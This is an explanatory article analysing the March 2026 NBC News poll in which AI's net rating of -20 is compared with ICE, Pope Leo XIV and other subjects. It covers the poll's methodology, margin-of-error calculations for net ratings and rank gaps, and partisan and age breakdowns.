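# AI's net rating beside ICE, Pope Leo and other figures in the March 2026 NBC News poll

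## What the poll asked and how the 14 subjects scored

In March 2026 the American broadcaster NBC News published a national poll in which registered voters rated their feelings toward 14 people, groups, places and topics, including artificial intelligence (AI). Of the voters who rated AI, 26% felt positive and 46% felt negative, which gives it a net rating (the percentage positive minus the percentage negative) of -20. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal agency at the center of President Donald Trump's deportation campaign, scored -18. Pope Leo XIV had the highest score, +34. Only the Democratic Party (-22) and Iran (-53) scored lower than AI, as Angelo reported in *People really hate AI but not as much as Iran—or Democrats* (2026).

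These figures come from the toplines that NBC News (2026) released, which list the full questionnaire with the overall percentage for each answer. News reports often call the net rating "net favorability".

### Who ran the poll, and whom they interviewed

Hart Research, the Democratic pollster, and Public Opinion Strategies, the Republican one, run the NBC News poll together. According to Hart's *Our Story*, Hart has held its role since the poll began in 1989. Public Opinion Strategies joined in 2004. The pairing presumably guards against slanted wording, since each firm has a reason to object to questions that favor the other party. Neither has an obvious partisan stake in how AI scores.

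The pollsters interviewed 1,000 people from Friday 27 February to Tuesday 3 March 2026. They spoke to 620 on cellphones, and another 309 filled in an online survey sent by text message. The toplines don't give the interview method for the other 71. They were most likely called on landlines, but this is a guess.

The online portion matters when comparing these ratings with older ones. For the poll of 30 October to 2 November 2024, NBC News (2024) listed 849 cellphone interviews out of 1,000 and no online survey. In March 2026, almost a third of respondents answered online, without an interviewer. People sometimes answer differently online than when speaking to an interviewer, so a change in ratings between the two polls could partly reflect the change of method.

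All 1,000 respondents were registered voters, so the results describe the electorate rather than the whole population. Democrats and Republicans each made up 42% of the sample, including people who leaned toward either party, and 12% called themselves strictly independent. In the 2024 presidential election, 45% reported voting for Trump and 44% for Kamala Harris. The even split between the parties pulls the net rating of any strongly partisan subject toward zero, because one side's approval offsets the other's dislike. A quarter of the sample was under 35 and another quarter was 65 or older. About 38% had at least a four-year college degree, and 20% considered themselves Catholic, which is relevant because Pope Leo ranked first.

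The pollsters give a margin of error of ±3.10 percentage points for the full sample. At 95% confidence, chance in drawing the sample should shift a single percentage, such as AI's 26%, by no more than that amount. Judging whether net ratings of -20 and -18 really differ requires a separate calculation.

### The feeling question

All 14 ratings come from one question. The pollsters introduced a list of "several terms, public figures, places, and groups" and asked respondents how they felt about each one. The five possible answers ran from "very positive" through "somewhat positive", "neutral" and "somewhat negative" to "very negative". Respondents who did not know a name could say so or mark it on the screen. The pollsters grouped them with people who were not sure in a "don't know" column, separate from the neutral answers. For AI, 27% chose "neutral" and only 1% were in the "don't know"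 column.

Each respondent got the list in a random order, so some rated AI right after ICE and others right after the pope or Iran. Rating one subject can still affect how a respondent rates the next, but random order spreads this effect across the whole list, so no subject is always helped or hurt by following the same one.

The pollsters spelled out the two abbreviated names, as "AI, that is Artificial Intelligence" and "ICE, that is Immigration and Customs Enforcement". ICE's full name describes the agency's work, but AI's adds little for someone who knows the abbreviation. The wording did not define AI or mention any chatbot, company or particular use. The pollsters also did not explain "Sanctuary Cities", a term for cities that limit their cooperation with federal immigration enforcement.

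Every respondent reached the list after rating Trump's performance as president and his handling of border security, immigration and the situation in Iran. Half the sample had also rated his handling of foreign policy, and the other half his handling of inflation. Thinking about Trump and immigration just before rating ICE may have hardened opinions of the agency on both sides, but the poll has no comparison group that would show this. AI first came up in the list, and later questions covered which party would deal with it better, its risks and benefits, and whether the respondent had used it lately.

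The earlier questions about Trump measure job approval, which is whether people approve of how an office-holder or agency does its work. Feelings can differ from job approval, even for one person in one interview. In this poll, 44% of voters approved of Trump's job performance and 54% disapproved, a net rating of -10. The same voters' feelings about him were 41% positive and 53% negative, a net rating of -12. The two-point difference is small partly because few Americans are undecided about Trump. It could be much larger for an agency or a technology.

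The toplines for the feeling question include ratings of Trump going back to July 1990. Other subjects have shorter records: ICE's starts in 2018, and AI has only one rating, from March 2026.

### The ratings of all 14 subjects

The net rating is the percentage of voters who felt positive minus the percentage who felt negative. For AI, 5% of voters answered "very positive" and 21% "somewhat positive", for a total of 26% positive. Another 24% answered "somewhat negative" and 22% "very negative", for a total of 46% negative. AI's net rating is therefore -20, on a scale from -100, if everyone felt negative, to +100, if everyone felt positive. "Very negative" and "somewhat negative" answers lower the rating equally. The subtraction leaves out neutral and "don't know" answers, but the pollsters included them in the total when calculating the percentages.

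Most of the people on the list hold or held high office in Washington. JD Vance is vice president and Marco Rubio is secretary of state. Harris, the former vice president, lost the 2024 election to Trump. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez is a Democratic congresswoman from New York, and Gavin Newsom is the Democratic governor of California. Stephen Colbert is a late-night television comedian.

| Subject | Positive (%) | Neutral (%) | Negative (%) | Don't know or not sure (%) | Net rating |
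|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Pope Leo XIV | 42 | 36 | 8 | 14 | +34 |
| Stephen Colbert* | 35 | 21 | 25 | 19 | +10 |
| Marco Rubio | 34 | 14 | 41 | 11 | -7 |
| Sanctuary cities | 33 | 18 | 43 | 6 | -10 |
| JD Vance | 38 | 10 | 49 | 3 | -11 |
| Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez | 31 | 12 | 42 | 15 | -11 |
| Donald Trump | 41 | 6 | 53 | – | -12 |
| The Republican Party | 37 | 12 | 51 | – | -14 |
| Kamala Harris | 34 | 14 | 51 | 1 | -17 |
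| Gavin Newsom | 27 | 15 | 45 | 13 | -18 |
| ICE | 38 | 6 | 56 | – | -18 |
| AI | 26 | 27 | 46 | 1 | -20 |
| The Democratic Party | 30 | 17 | 52 | 1 | -22 |
| Iran** | 8 | 28 | 61 | 3 | -53 |

\* Half the sample. \*\* 753 respondents, from 28 February on. A dash marks a column for which the toplines print no percentage.

Twelve of the 14 subjects have negative net ratings, and eleven of those fall between -7 (Rubio) and -22 (the Democratic Party). AI is near the bottom of that range at -20, two points below ICE and Newsom and two above the Democratic Party. AI stands out more for its positive share of 26%, which The Washington Times (2026) noted is the second lowest on the list. Only Iran's is lower, at 8%, though Newsom's is just one point higher than AI's.

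Voters can answer quite differently about two subjects with the same net rating. Newsom and ICE are both at -18, but 94% of voters felt positive or negative about ICE, while 28% were neutral about Newsom or could not rate him. Leo's lead comes from his low negative share. Only 8% of voters felt negative about him, compared with 53% for Trump, though their positive shares were nearly equal at 42% and 41%.

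Two rows are based on fewer interviews than the others. The pollsters split the sample into halves, Form A and Form B, to fit in more questions, and only Form B included Colbert. A half-sample of about 500 people has a margin of error of roughly ±4.4 points by the usual formula.

The pollsters began asking for feelings toward Iran on 28 February, the second day of interviews. They asked everyone from then on, which produced 753 ratings with a margin of about ±3.6 points, so the other 247 of the 1,000 interviews took place on 27 February. From the second day they also asked whether the United States should have taken military action against Iran. To make room, probably to keep the interview from growing longer, they began putting a question on tariffs to only one half of the sample and a question on the rich and powerful to only the other half. Every rating of Iran in the table therefore dates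 from the day the American attack began or the three days after it, while the ratings of AI, ICE and Leo also include interviews from before the attack.

### ICE and Pope Leo in the news

ICE is part of the Department of Homeland Security. It grew out of the reorganization of the federal government after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and began work in 2003. ICE describes its main task as enforcing federal law on border control, customs, trade and immigration. By early 2026, public debate about the agency was almost entirely about immigration, and much of it concerned one city.

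On 1 December 2025 the Trump administration launched Operation Metro Surge, a crackdown in Minnesota that drew a lawsuit from the state, Minneapolis and St. Paul (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2026). On 7 January an ICE agent shot and killed Renee Good, a 37-year-old mother of three, in her vehicle in Minneapolis. Wild and Riess (2026) identify the agent as Jonathan Ross in *Family of Renee Good sues US government and Trump officials*. On 24 January federal officers shot and killed Alex Pretti, a 37-year-old intensive care nurse, during a protest in the city. The deaths set off national outrage and calls to rein in immigration enforcement, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Minnesota prosecutors obtain long withheld evidence in investigation into protest shooting deaths* (2026). The operation ended in February, after thousands of ICE agents had left the state. The poll's first interviews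 took place less than five weeks after Pretti's death.

The officers who shot Pretti did not work for ICE, although his death is often told as part of ICE's story. Kim, Catalini and Karnowski (2026), in *2 federal officers fired shots during encounter that killed Alex Pretti*, cite a notice to Congress that identifies the shooters as a Border Patrol officer and a Customs and Border Protection officer. Border Patrol is part of Customs and Border Protection, which is a separate agency from ICE within Homeland Security. Probably few voters distinguished between the agencies when they rated ICE a month later, so the rating may well reflect the whole crackdown, including the actions of officers from other agencies.

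The College of Cardinals elected Leo on 8 May 2025, making him the first pope from the United States. Born Robert Prevost, he grew up in the suburbs south of Chicago, worked for decades as an Augustinian missionary and became bishop of Chiclayo in Peru. National Catholic Reporter's article on the poll notes that much of the American public knew little about him before his election. Ten months later, half of the voters polled still had neither a positive nor a negative view of him, with 36% neutral and 14% unsure or unfamiliar with his name. He did have some association with politics, because reporters had often asked him about American affairs, including the immigration crackdown.

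### What happened during the interviews

Two large news stories broke during the polling, one of them about AI. On 27 February, the first day of interviews, the Trump administration ordered all federal agencies to stop using the technology of Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also announced that the company would be labeled a supply chain risk, which could keep military contractors from doing business with it. Associated Press' *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech* (2026) called the clash unusually public. Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) traces it to months of negotiations over military use of Claude, in which the two sides could not agree on two exceptions the company wanted, for mass domestic surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons.

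The next morning the United States and Israel launched a major attack on Iran, and Iran responded by firing missiles and drones at Israel and American bases in the region, as Fortune (2026) reported. Three quarters of the interviews took place that day or later.

In *People Really, Really Despise AI*, Tangermann raises the possibility that news of the Anthropic dispute and of the military's use of AI to choose targets in Iran affected voters' views of AI, but leaves open how much. The toplines cannot show whether it did, because they include no earlier rating of AI to compare with -20 and do not separate the answers by day. Even a daily breakdown would be of limited use, because only 247 people answered on 27 February, giving a margin of error of about six points on each percentage, and some of them may already have heard about the dispute.

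## Whether AI really ranks below ICE

AI's net rating of -20 is two points below ICE's -18, but that order could be misleading. A net rating is only one way to combine five possible answers into a single number, and some other ways put AI above ICE. The poll also sampled 1,000 registered voters, few enough that chance alone could produce a two-point gap.

### Other ways to score the same answers

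Voters' answers about AI, from "very positive" to "very negative", were 5%, 21%, 27%, 24% and 22%. Their answers about ICE were 26%, 12%, 6%, 9% and 47%. About 73% of voters gave ICE one of the two extreme answers, compared with about 27% for AI.

AI's net rating is only two points below ICE's because two larger differences nearly cancel. AI's positive share is 12 points lower than ICE's (26% against 38%), which lowers its net rating, but its negative share is also 10 points lower (46% against 56%), which raises it.

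Other scorings of the toplines that NBC News released give these results:

| Measure | AI | ICE | AI's place of 14 | ICE's place of 14 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Net rating | -20 | -18 | 12 | 10 (tied) |
| Positive share | 26% | 38% | 13 | 3 (tied) |
| Positive share among those who took a side | 36% | 40% | 13 | 9 |
| Mean score | -0.37 | -0.39 | 9 | 10 |
| "Very positive" minus "very negative" | -17 | -21 | 6 | 9 (tied) |
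| Negative share (lowest first) | 46% | 56% | 7 | 13 |
| "Very negative" share (lowest first) | 22% | 47% | 3 | 13 (tied) |

AI's rank is worst when subjects are ordered by positive share, the percentage of voters who view them positively. This measure treats neutral answers the same as negative ones, and more than a quarter of voters were neutral about AI, so it drops to 13th. Few voters were neutral about ICE, which ties with Vance for third.

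Leaving out the voters who took no side helps AI very little. Among the rest, 26 / (26 + 46), or 36%, view AI positively, and 38 / (38 + 56), or 40%, view ICE positively. AI is 13th again, but the Democratic Party is only half a point ahead of it, a gap that rounding in the toplines could explain. This measure is fair only if the neutral voters had no leaning, and voters weren't asked what they meant by "neutral".

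AI ranks much better when only negative views are counted. It has the seventh-lowest negative share, and ICE has the second-highest. A low negative share can come from being well liked or from being little known, so it doesn't measure popularity, but it is relevant to claims about hatred. If hating something means feeling "very negative" about it, more than twice as many voters hated ICE as hated AI, despite Gizmodo's headline, *People Hate AI Even More Than They Hate ICE, Poll Finds*. Only Leo (4%) and Colbert (19%) had a smaller "very negative" share than AI. ICE and Trump had the largest, at 47% each.

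The mean score uses all five answers. It counts "very positive" as +2, "somewhat positive" as +1, "neutral" as 0, "somewhat negative" as -1 and "very negative" as -2, then averages over everyone who gave a rating:

- AI: (2 × 5 + 21 - 24 - 2 × 22) / 99 = -37 / 99 = -0.37
- ICE: (2 × 26 + 12 - 9 - 2 × 47) / 100 = -39 / 100 = -0.39

The divisor for AI is 99 because 1% of voters could not rate it. AI scores slightly higher than ICE here because its critics are milder. Of its 46 negative percentage points, 24 are "somewhat negative", compared with 9 of ICE's 56.

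The survey doesn't establish that a "very" answer should count exactly twice as much as a "somewhat" answer. The net rating counts them equally. If a "very" answer counts one and a half times as much as a "somewhat" answer, AI and ICE tie, and AI ranks above ICE only if it counts for more than that. The order therefore depends on a judgment about how much more a strong feeling should count than a mild one.

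Leo's rank also depends on the measure used. His net rating is 46 points higher than Trump's, but only one of those points comes from his larger positive share. The other 45 come from his smaller negative share. If only "very positive" answers counted, Trump would rank first with 29% and Leo fifth with 23%, behind Vance, ICE and Rubio as well. Leo's 54-point lead over AI is split more evenly, with 16 points from his larger positive share and 38 from his smaller negative share.

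None of these scoring methods is the single correct one. The net rating is a reasonable summary if likes and dislikes matter equally and their strength doesn't matter. But it leaves out the biggest difference between AI and ICE, which is that voters felt far more strongly about ICE.

### The margin of error of a net rating

The published margin of ±3.10 points matches the usual formula for a single percentage: 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000) = 0.031. The square root is the standard error, which measures how much a result typically varies by chance from one sample to the next. Multiplying it by 1.96 gives the margin for 95% confidence. The two 0.5s represent a result of 50%, where the margin is widest. For AI's positive share of 26%, the margin is 2.7 points.

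The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR, 2015) pointed out that a margin of this kind does not apply to the spread between two candidates, although people often read it that way. A net rating is also a spread, between the positive and negative shares, so it needs its own margin, and the gap between two net ratings needs another.

*Practical Guidance on Calculating Sampling Error in Election Polls* (Le, Diop and Al-Emadi, 2013) shows how to find the margin of error for a spread. The method also works for net ratings if each voter is scored +1 for a positive answer, -1 for a negative one and 0 for anything else. If p is the positive share and q the negative share, as decimals, the average score is p - q, which is the net rating.

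The next step is the variance, which measures how much the scores differ between voters. It equals the average of the squared scores minus the square of the average score. Squaring turns both +1 and -1 into 1, so the average of the squared scores is simply p + q, the share of voters who took a side. Dividing by n, the number of interviews, gives the variance of the net rating:

variance = (p + q - (p - q)²) / n

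The standard error is the square root of this. For AI:

- p + q = 0.26 + 0.46 = 0.72
- (p - q)² = (-0.20)² = 0.04
- variance = (0.72 - 0.04) / 1,000 = 0.00068
- standard error = 0.026, or 2.6 points

For ICE, the variance is (0.94 - 0.0324) / 1,000, which gives a standard error of 3.0 points. Multiplying the standard errors by 1.96 gives margins of ±5.1 points for AI and ±5.9 for ICE. The likely ranges are about -25 to -15 for AI and -24 to -12 for ICE. ICE's margin is wider because nearly everyone took a side, and a voter who switches sides moves the net rating twice as far as one who switches to neutral.

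Doubling a poll's published margin of error works well for judging a lead when almost everyone picks one of two candidates, but it overstates the uncertainty when many people pick neither. Some guides recommend doubling. Pew Research Center's *5 key things to know about the margin of error in election polls* describes the margin for a candidate's lead as generally about twice the margin for one candidate. *The ‘Margin of Error’ for Differences in Polls* (Franklin, 2002) gives an example from a poll of 735 Republican primary voters in North Carolina, in which Rudy Giuliani led Newt Gingrich by 31% to 25%. The correct margin for that six-point lead is 5.4 points, so the lead is larger than the margin. Doubling gives 7.2 points, which would make the lead seem too small to trust.

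For AI, doubling would give 6.2 points instead of 5.1. The difference isn't large, but it matters for subjects near the edge.

### Testing the two-point gap

The same 1,000 people rated both AI and ICE, so their answers on the two may be related. If people who like ICE also tend to like AI, a sample that happens to include too many of them will raise both net ratings and leave the gap largely unchanged. If people who like ICE tend to dislike AI, the same sampling error will raise ICE's rating and lower AI's, which changes the gap more.

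The formula allows for this with a term called the covariance, as Chetverikov, Mogstad and colleagues (2024), in *csranks*, set out for comparisons of this kind:

variance of the gap = variance for AI + variance for ICE - 2 × covariance

The covariance equals the correlation between the two sets of scores multiplied by the two standard errors. The toplines give totals for each subject but don't show how individual voters combined their answers, so the correlation is unknown. Three assumptions give a sense of its effect:

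| Assumed correlation between feelings toward AI and ICE | Margin of error for the gap |
|---|---:|
| +0.3 | ±6.5 points |
| 0 | ±7.8 points |
| -0.3 | ±8.9 points |

The observed gap is two points, much smaller than any of the three margins of error. If ratings of AI and ICE are uncorrelated, the likely range runs from ICE about 10 points ahead to AI about 6 points ahead.

The two-point gap between AI and ICE is within the margin of error, however closely voters' answers about the two were correlated. ICE's positive share is 12 points higher than AI's, so at least 12% of voters felt positive about ICE but not about AI. ICE's negative share is also 10 points higher, so at least 10% felt negative about ICE but not about AI. These groups can't overlap, so at least 22% of voters answered differently about the two. Even if everyone else gave the same answer about both, the gap would have a margin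 of error of ±2.9 points, and the real margin is almost certainly much larger.

The two-point gap is within the margin of error, but it is still weak evidence that AI really has a lower net rating than ICE. For someone with no earlier reason to expect either order, the chance that AI is lower is about 70% given this poll. If all voters rated AI and ICE the same, and their answers about the two were unrelated, about six in ten samples of this size would still show a gap of at least two points in either direction. The gap would have closed if ten respondents had rated AI positively instead of negatively.

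The differences between the positive shares and between the negative shares are much more certain. The 12-point difference in positive answers has a margin of at most ±4.9 points, and the 10-point difference in negative answers has a margin of at most ±6.1, whatever the correlation. The poll therefore shows that fewer voters liked AI than liked ICE and that fewer disliked it, but it can't establish which has the lower net rating.

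#### Rounding

The toplines give whole percentages, so rounding adds a little uncertainty. In many polls, the totals don't quite match the sum of their printed parts. Fox News (2026), for example, warns that its totals may be a point higher or lower. In the NBC News table, all 28 positive and negative totals match exactly. If the pollsters had rounded the totals separately, about a quarter should have been off by a point, so they most likely added figures they had already rounded.

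Each net rating therefore combines four rounded numbers, and the gap between AI and ICE combines eight. Each number could be off by about half a point, so rounding could shift the gap by as much as four points, enough to reverse the order within the sample. That is unlikely, because the errors would have to push the gap in the same direction. Rounding typically changes the gap by less than one point, and including it raises the margin of error only from 7.8 to about 8.0 points.

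#### Weighting

Weighting usually matters more. Some groups are harder to reach, so pollsters commonly count the answers of underrepresented groups more heavily. This makes the sample more like the electorate but the results less precise, because a few people's answers can count for a lot. The design effect is the factor by which weighting increases the variance. In an example from Langer Research's *MoE Machine*, an online calculator, a design effect of 1.5 raises the margin of error for 1,000 interviews from 3.1 points to 3.8. Langer Research adds that many published polls leave the design effect out.

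NBC News's margin of ±3.10 is the figure for a sample with no design effect, so it doesn't account for weighting. Marist Poll (2026) interviewed 1,591 adults in the same week, from 2 to 4 March, and reported a design effect of 1.32, which its margins already included. The same design effect would widen every margin in the NBC News poll by about 15%, raising the margin for the gap between AI and ICE from 7.8 to 9.0 points. This is only a rough guide because Marist used a different mix of interviews, so the right figure for NBC News could be higher or lower.

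### Which subjects really differ from AI

The same test works for the other subjects on the list. The margins below assume that feelings toward each subject are uncorrelated with feelings toward AI, and they allow for the smaller numbers of people who rated Colbert (about 500) and Iran (753). The last column adds a design effect of 1.32.

| Subject | Points above or below AI | Margin of error | Margin with weighting |
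|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Pope Leo XIV | +54 | ±6.4 | ±7.3 |
| Stephen Colbert | +30 | ±8.5 | ±9.7 |
| Marco Rubio | +13 | ±7.4 | ±8.5 |
| Sanctuary cities | +10 | ±7.4 | ±8.5 |
| JD Vance | +9 | ±7.7 | ±8.8 |
| Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez | +9 | ±7.3 | ±8.4 |
| Donald Trump | +8 | ±7.9 | ±9.0 |
| The Republican Party | +6 | ±7.7 | ±8.8 |
| Kamala Harris | +3 | ±7.6 | ±8.7 |
| Gavin Newsom | +2 | ±7.2 | ±8.3 |
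| ICE | +2 | ±7.8 | ±9.0 |
| The Democratic Party | -2 | ±7.5 | ±8.6 |
| Iran | -33 | ±6.9 | ±7.9 |

Leo and Colbert clearly scored higher than AI, and Iran clearly scored lower. No plausible correlation or design effect changes that. Rubio is also fairly safely ahead of AI. Sanctuary cities, Vance and Ocasio-Cortez differ from AI by more than the margin of error, though Vance only barely does once the margin allows for weighting.

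Trump's eight-point lead over AI is borderline, since it just exceeds the simple margin but falls inside the weighted one. The poll cannot distinguish AI's rating from those of the Republican Party, Harris, Newsom, ICE or the Democratic Party. These six subjects are at the lower end of the table, and their order could easily change in another sample.

The Washington Examiner's *ICE is more popular than Democrats, NBC poll shows* (2026) has the same problem, since it rests on a four-point gap between ICE and the Democratic Party. The margin of error on that gap is about eight points if feelings toward the two are unrelated, and closer to ten if their correlation is -0.5. A negative correlation seems likely, since many people who like ICE presumably dislike the Democrats.

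### How certain AI's place in the table is

Ranking AI 12th of 14 means comparing it with each of the 13 other subjects. A 5% chance of wrongly finding a difference is reasonable for one comparison, but the chance of making at least one such error across all 13 is well above 5%. A range for AI's rank has to allow for this.

Mogstad, Romano and colleagues (2020), in *Inference for Ranks with Applications to Mobility across Neighborhoods and Academic Achievement*, developed a way to calculate such ranges. They put a margin of error around the gap between one item and each of the others, making the margins wide enough to contain all the true gaps at once with 95% confidence. Then they count how many items are clearly higher and how many are clearly lower, leaving the rest as items that could be either.

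Their simplest example ranks five American commuting zones, areas where people live and work, by a measure of how well children move up the income ladder. Trenton comes third. Linton is clearly above it and Albany clearly below, but the data don't show whether Trenton ranks above or below Gordon or Jordan. Trenton's true place could therefore be second, third or fourth.

A rough version of this for AI splits the 5% risk of error equally among its 13 comparisons, which widens each margin from 1.96 standard errors to 2.89. Sanctuary cities are no longer clearly ahead of AI, because their 10-point lead is smaller than the new margin of 10.9, and neither are Vance, Ocasio-Cortez or Trump. Only Leo, Colbert and Rubio remain clearly above AI, and only Iran remains clearly below it.

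AI's true place could therefore be from 4th to 13th, or from 8th to 13th without the stricter standard. These ranges again assume no correlation between the ratings, so their limits are approximate. The same calculation for ICE gives 3rd to 13th, but the assumption is harder to defend there because many of the same voters probably like both ICE and Rubio. A positive correlation would make a difference between their ratings easier to detect.

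Different statistical methods can give different ranges of possible ranks from the same poll. Bazylik, Mogstad and colleagues (2024), in *Finite- and Large-Sample Inference for Ranks using Multinomial Data*, ranked Australian parties by their support in a 2019 election survey. In Greater Melbourne, one method put the Greens in fourth place with no uncertainty at the chosen confidence level, while another put them anywhere from third to seventh. The more precise method relies on each person choosing one party, so it doesn't apply directly to a poll in which everyone rates a whole list.

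During the 2016 presidential campaign, television networks used averages of recent polls to decide which Republican candidates to invite to their prime-time debates. Sometimes only tenths of a point separated the candidates. AAPOR's *Margin of Sampling Error/Credibility Interval* (2023) explains that this made it impossible to rank all the candidates with confidence, and the association cautioned against using polls for this purpose.

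### Errors that the margin leaves out

All the margins so far measure only the effect of chance in choosing whom to interview. A poll can also be wrong because some kinds of people refuse to take part, the question's wording sways respondents, or respondents don't answer frankly. AAPOR notes that pollsters cannot measure these errors, so no poll has a known overall margin of error.

Election results offer a partial check on polling error. *Survey Statistics* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, discusses research by Shirani-Mehr, Rothschild, Goel and Gelman on 4,221 polls taken shortly before 608 state-level elections between 1998 and 2014. The total error was about twice what most of the reported margins implied. If the same were true of the NBC News poll, the margin of error for the gap between AI and ICE would be roughly 16 points, and only Leo, Colbert and Iran would clearly differ from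 AI.

Doubling the reported margin isn't a general rule, however. *Survey Statistics Total Margin of Error II* (2026) discusses a comment by Raphael Nishimura, who objected that these other errors don't shrink as a sample grows, while the reported margin does. A small, carefully drawn sample can have a wide margin and still be more accurate than a huge sample of poor quality. Gelman agreed that it would be a mistake to treat the factor of two as a general principle. Polls on feelings toward AI also can't be checked against an election result, as polls on voting can.

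Some polling errors affect the gap between AI and ICE less than they affect either rating. If the people who agreed to take part were gloomier than other voters about everything, AI and ICE would both score too low, but the gap might barely change. An error in the balance between the parties is a bigger problem for the gap. Too many Republicans in the sample would probably raise ICE's net rating, and there is no reason to expect AI's to rise by the same amount.

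Survey results can easily differ by more than two points. Among registered voters, Marist Poll found 40% approving of Trump's job performance and 57% disapproving, a net rating of -17, while the NBC News poll found -10 in the same week. Chance could explain the seven-point difference, but it is more than three times the gap between AI and ICE.

ICE's ratings vary too. Navigator Research (2026) put its net favorability at -22 among registered voters, in a survey that ended on 1 February. A week later, AP-NORC's *About 6 in 10 think Trump has gone too far* (2026) found that 32% of adults viewed ICE favorably and 60% unfavorably, a net rating of -28. Both figures are lower than AI's -20 in the NBC News poll, but they don't show that AI ranks above ICE, because the surveys used different questions and AP-NORC interviewed all adults, not just registered voters. A fair comparison requires asking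 the same people about both in the same way, as NBC News did.

Pew Research Center advises waiting to see whether later surveys repeat a surprising result. To confirm a real gap of two points, though, pollsters would need about 15,000 interviews, or 15 polls of this size, even if the two ratings were uncorrelated and the polls had no design effect. Opinion could easily shift before they had collected that many. ICE's net rating was -11 in NBC News' previous poll to measure it, in October 2025, seven points higher than in March.

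## Who likes and dislikes AI, ICE and Pope Leo

AI and ICE had nearly the same net rating, but different groups of voters liked and disliked them. Most Republicans liked ICE, and almost no Democrats did. Neither party had a large group that liked AI, and voters under 35 disliked it most. Half of voters neither liked nor disliked Pope Leo, and most of the rest liked him.

### AI by party, age, sex and class

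The toplines that NBC News released don't break down feelings toward AI by group, so those figures have to come from outlets that reported on the poll. Ranked Brief's *America Uses AI But Doesn't Trust It*, an anonymous online summary, has the fullest set. The last two columns below are estimates based on the sample's makeup and the usual formula for a net rating's margin of error.

| Group | Positive (%) | Negative (%) | Net rating | Voters (approx.) | Margin of error (approx.) |
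|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Republicans | 33 | 33 | 0 | 420 | ±8 |
| Independents | 26 | 48 | -22 | 120 | ±15 |
| Democrats | 20 | 56 | -36 | 420 | ±8 |
| Ages 18–34 | – | – | -44 | 250 | ±9 |
| Women 18–49 | – | – | -41 | 245 | ±9 |
| Men over 50 | – | – | +2 | 250 | ±11 |
| Upper-income | – | – | +2 | 190 | ±12 |

The margins in the last four rows are based on the assumption that 72% of each group took a side, as in the full sample. The upper-income margin is also based on the assumption that this group is the 19% of voters who called themselves upper middle class or well-to-do.

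The party figures come from an anonymous summary, which is a weak source, but weighting them by each party's share of the sample gives about 26% positive and 45% negative, within a point of the published totals.

The Washington Times reports the same three numbers for age and sex as Ranked Brief, but assigns -44 to men aged 18 to 34 and -41 to women of that age. Ranked Brief's version is more likely to be correct, because its groups of women aged 18 to 49 and men over 50 both come from splitting the sample at age 50. The difference hardly matters for voters under 35 as a whole, since their net rating is between -41 and -44 in both versions.

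These young voters are a quarter of the sample. Without them, AI's net rating would be about -12, so they account for a good part of its low score but not all of it.

Party affiliation doesn't explain why young people are so negative about AI. Among the 1,075 adults aged 18 to 34 in Axios' *Youth poll* (2026), 37% identified as Democrats, 26% as Republicans and 29% as independents. If young people in each group felt the same about AI as that group does overall, their net rating would be about -21, close to the rating from all voters. Their actual rating is about twice as negative. Worry about jobs may be one reason. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that seven in ten Americans expected AI to cut jobs, with Generation Z the most pessimistic.

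The age pattern may depend on the question, however. In web surveys of 6,594 people for a report that covers AI and jobs, Blue Rose Research (2026) found that 47% of people aged 18 to 34 were optimistic and 36% were pessimistic, while those 65 and over leaned slightly toward pessimism. Optimism isn't the same as liking something, but these results are a reason not to treat the age gap as settled.

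The party and income patterns have more support. In an April 2026 Fox News poll, where 97% of voters had a favorable or unfavorable view of AI, 53% of Republicans and 54% of voters in households earning at least $100,000 viewed it favorably. About 61% of Democrats viewed it unfavorably, as did 60% of women without a college degree. Catholics were among the more favorable groups, at 52%.

The party gap may have more to do with who is in power than with the technology. Pew Research Center has found Republicans and Democrats equally concerned about AI in daily life. But 54% of Republicans trusted the United States to regulate it effectively, compared with 44% of all Americans. If that trust depends on having a Republican president, the gap could shrink or reverse under a Democratic one.

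#### Small groups and missing ones

The figure for independents is the least certain in the table. If it covers only the 12% of voters who called themselves strictly independent, it is based on about 120 interviews, and their true net rating could be from about -37 to -7. If it also includes those who lean toward a party, the margin is closer to ±9. Other polls also have wider margins for independents. AP-NORC (2026) interviewed 1,150 adults in March and reported a margin of ±4.0 points for the full sample and ±8.8 for the 239 independents.

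Independents fall between the two parties in the NBC News poll, but they were slightly more negative than Democrats in the Fox News poll, with 64% viewing AI unfavorably. They were also more negative in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline*, a survey from February and March 2026, in which 52% of independents and 47% of Democrats expected AI to have a negative impact on the country over the next ten years. That survey had only 115 independents. It is safer to conclude that independents are clearly negative about AI than that they are more or less negative than Democrats.

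The larger differences are far too big to be due to chance. Republicans and Democrats are 36 points apart, with a margin of error of about 11, and voters under 35 are 46 points below men over 50, with a margin of about 14. Weighting would widen these margins somewhat, but both gaps would still be much larger than their margins.

Neither Ranked Brief nor The Washington Times gives AI's rating among women over 50, among the working-class and middle-class voters who made up 68% of the sample, or by race, education or religion. If the men and women in the sample were of similar ages, the toplines imply that men under 50 and women over 50 together gave AI a net rating of roughly -21.

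### ICE's ratings since 2018

NBC News has asked for feelings toward ICE five times, and the net rating was lower each time:

| Date | Positive (%) | Neutral (%) | Negative (%) | Don't know or not sure (%) | Net rating |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| April 2018* | 34 | 30 | 26 | 10 | +8 |
| July 2018 | 38 | 21 | 37 | 4 | +1 |
| September 2020 | 37 | 21 | 37 | 5 | 0 |
| October 2025 | 39 | 10 | 50 | 1 | -11 |
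| March 2026 | 38 | 6 | 56 | – | -18 |

\* All adults. The other rows are for registered voters.

ICE's positive share was 38% in both July 2018 and March 2026. Between those polls, the combined share of neutral and "don't know" answers fell by 19 points and the negative share rose by 19. Individual voters surely moved in both directions, but the net change was the same as if everyone who left the middle had turned against ICE. Since the first reading, the neutral share has fallen from 30% to 6%, although part of that drop could come from the switch from polling all adults to polling registered voters, who probably follow politics more closely.

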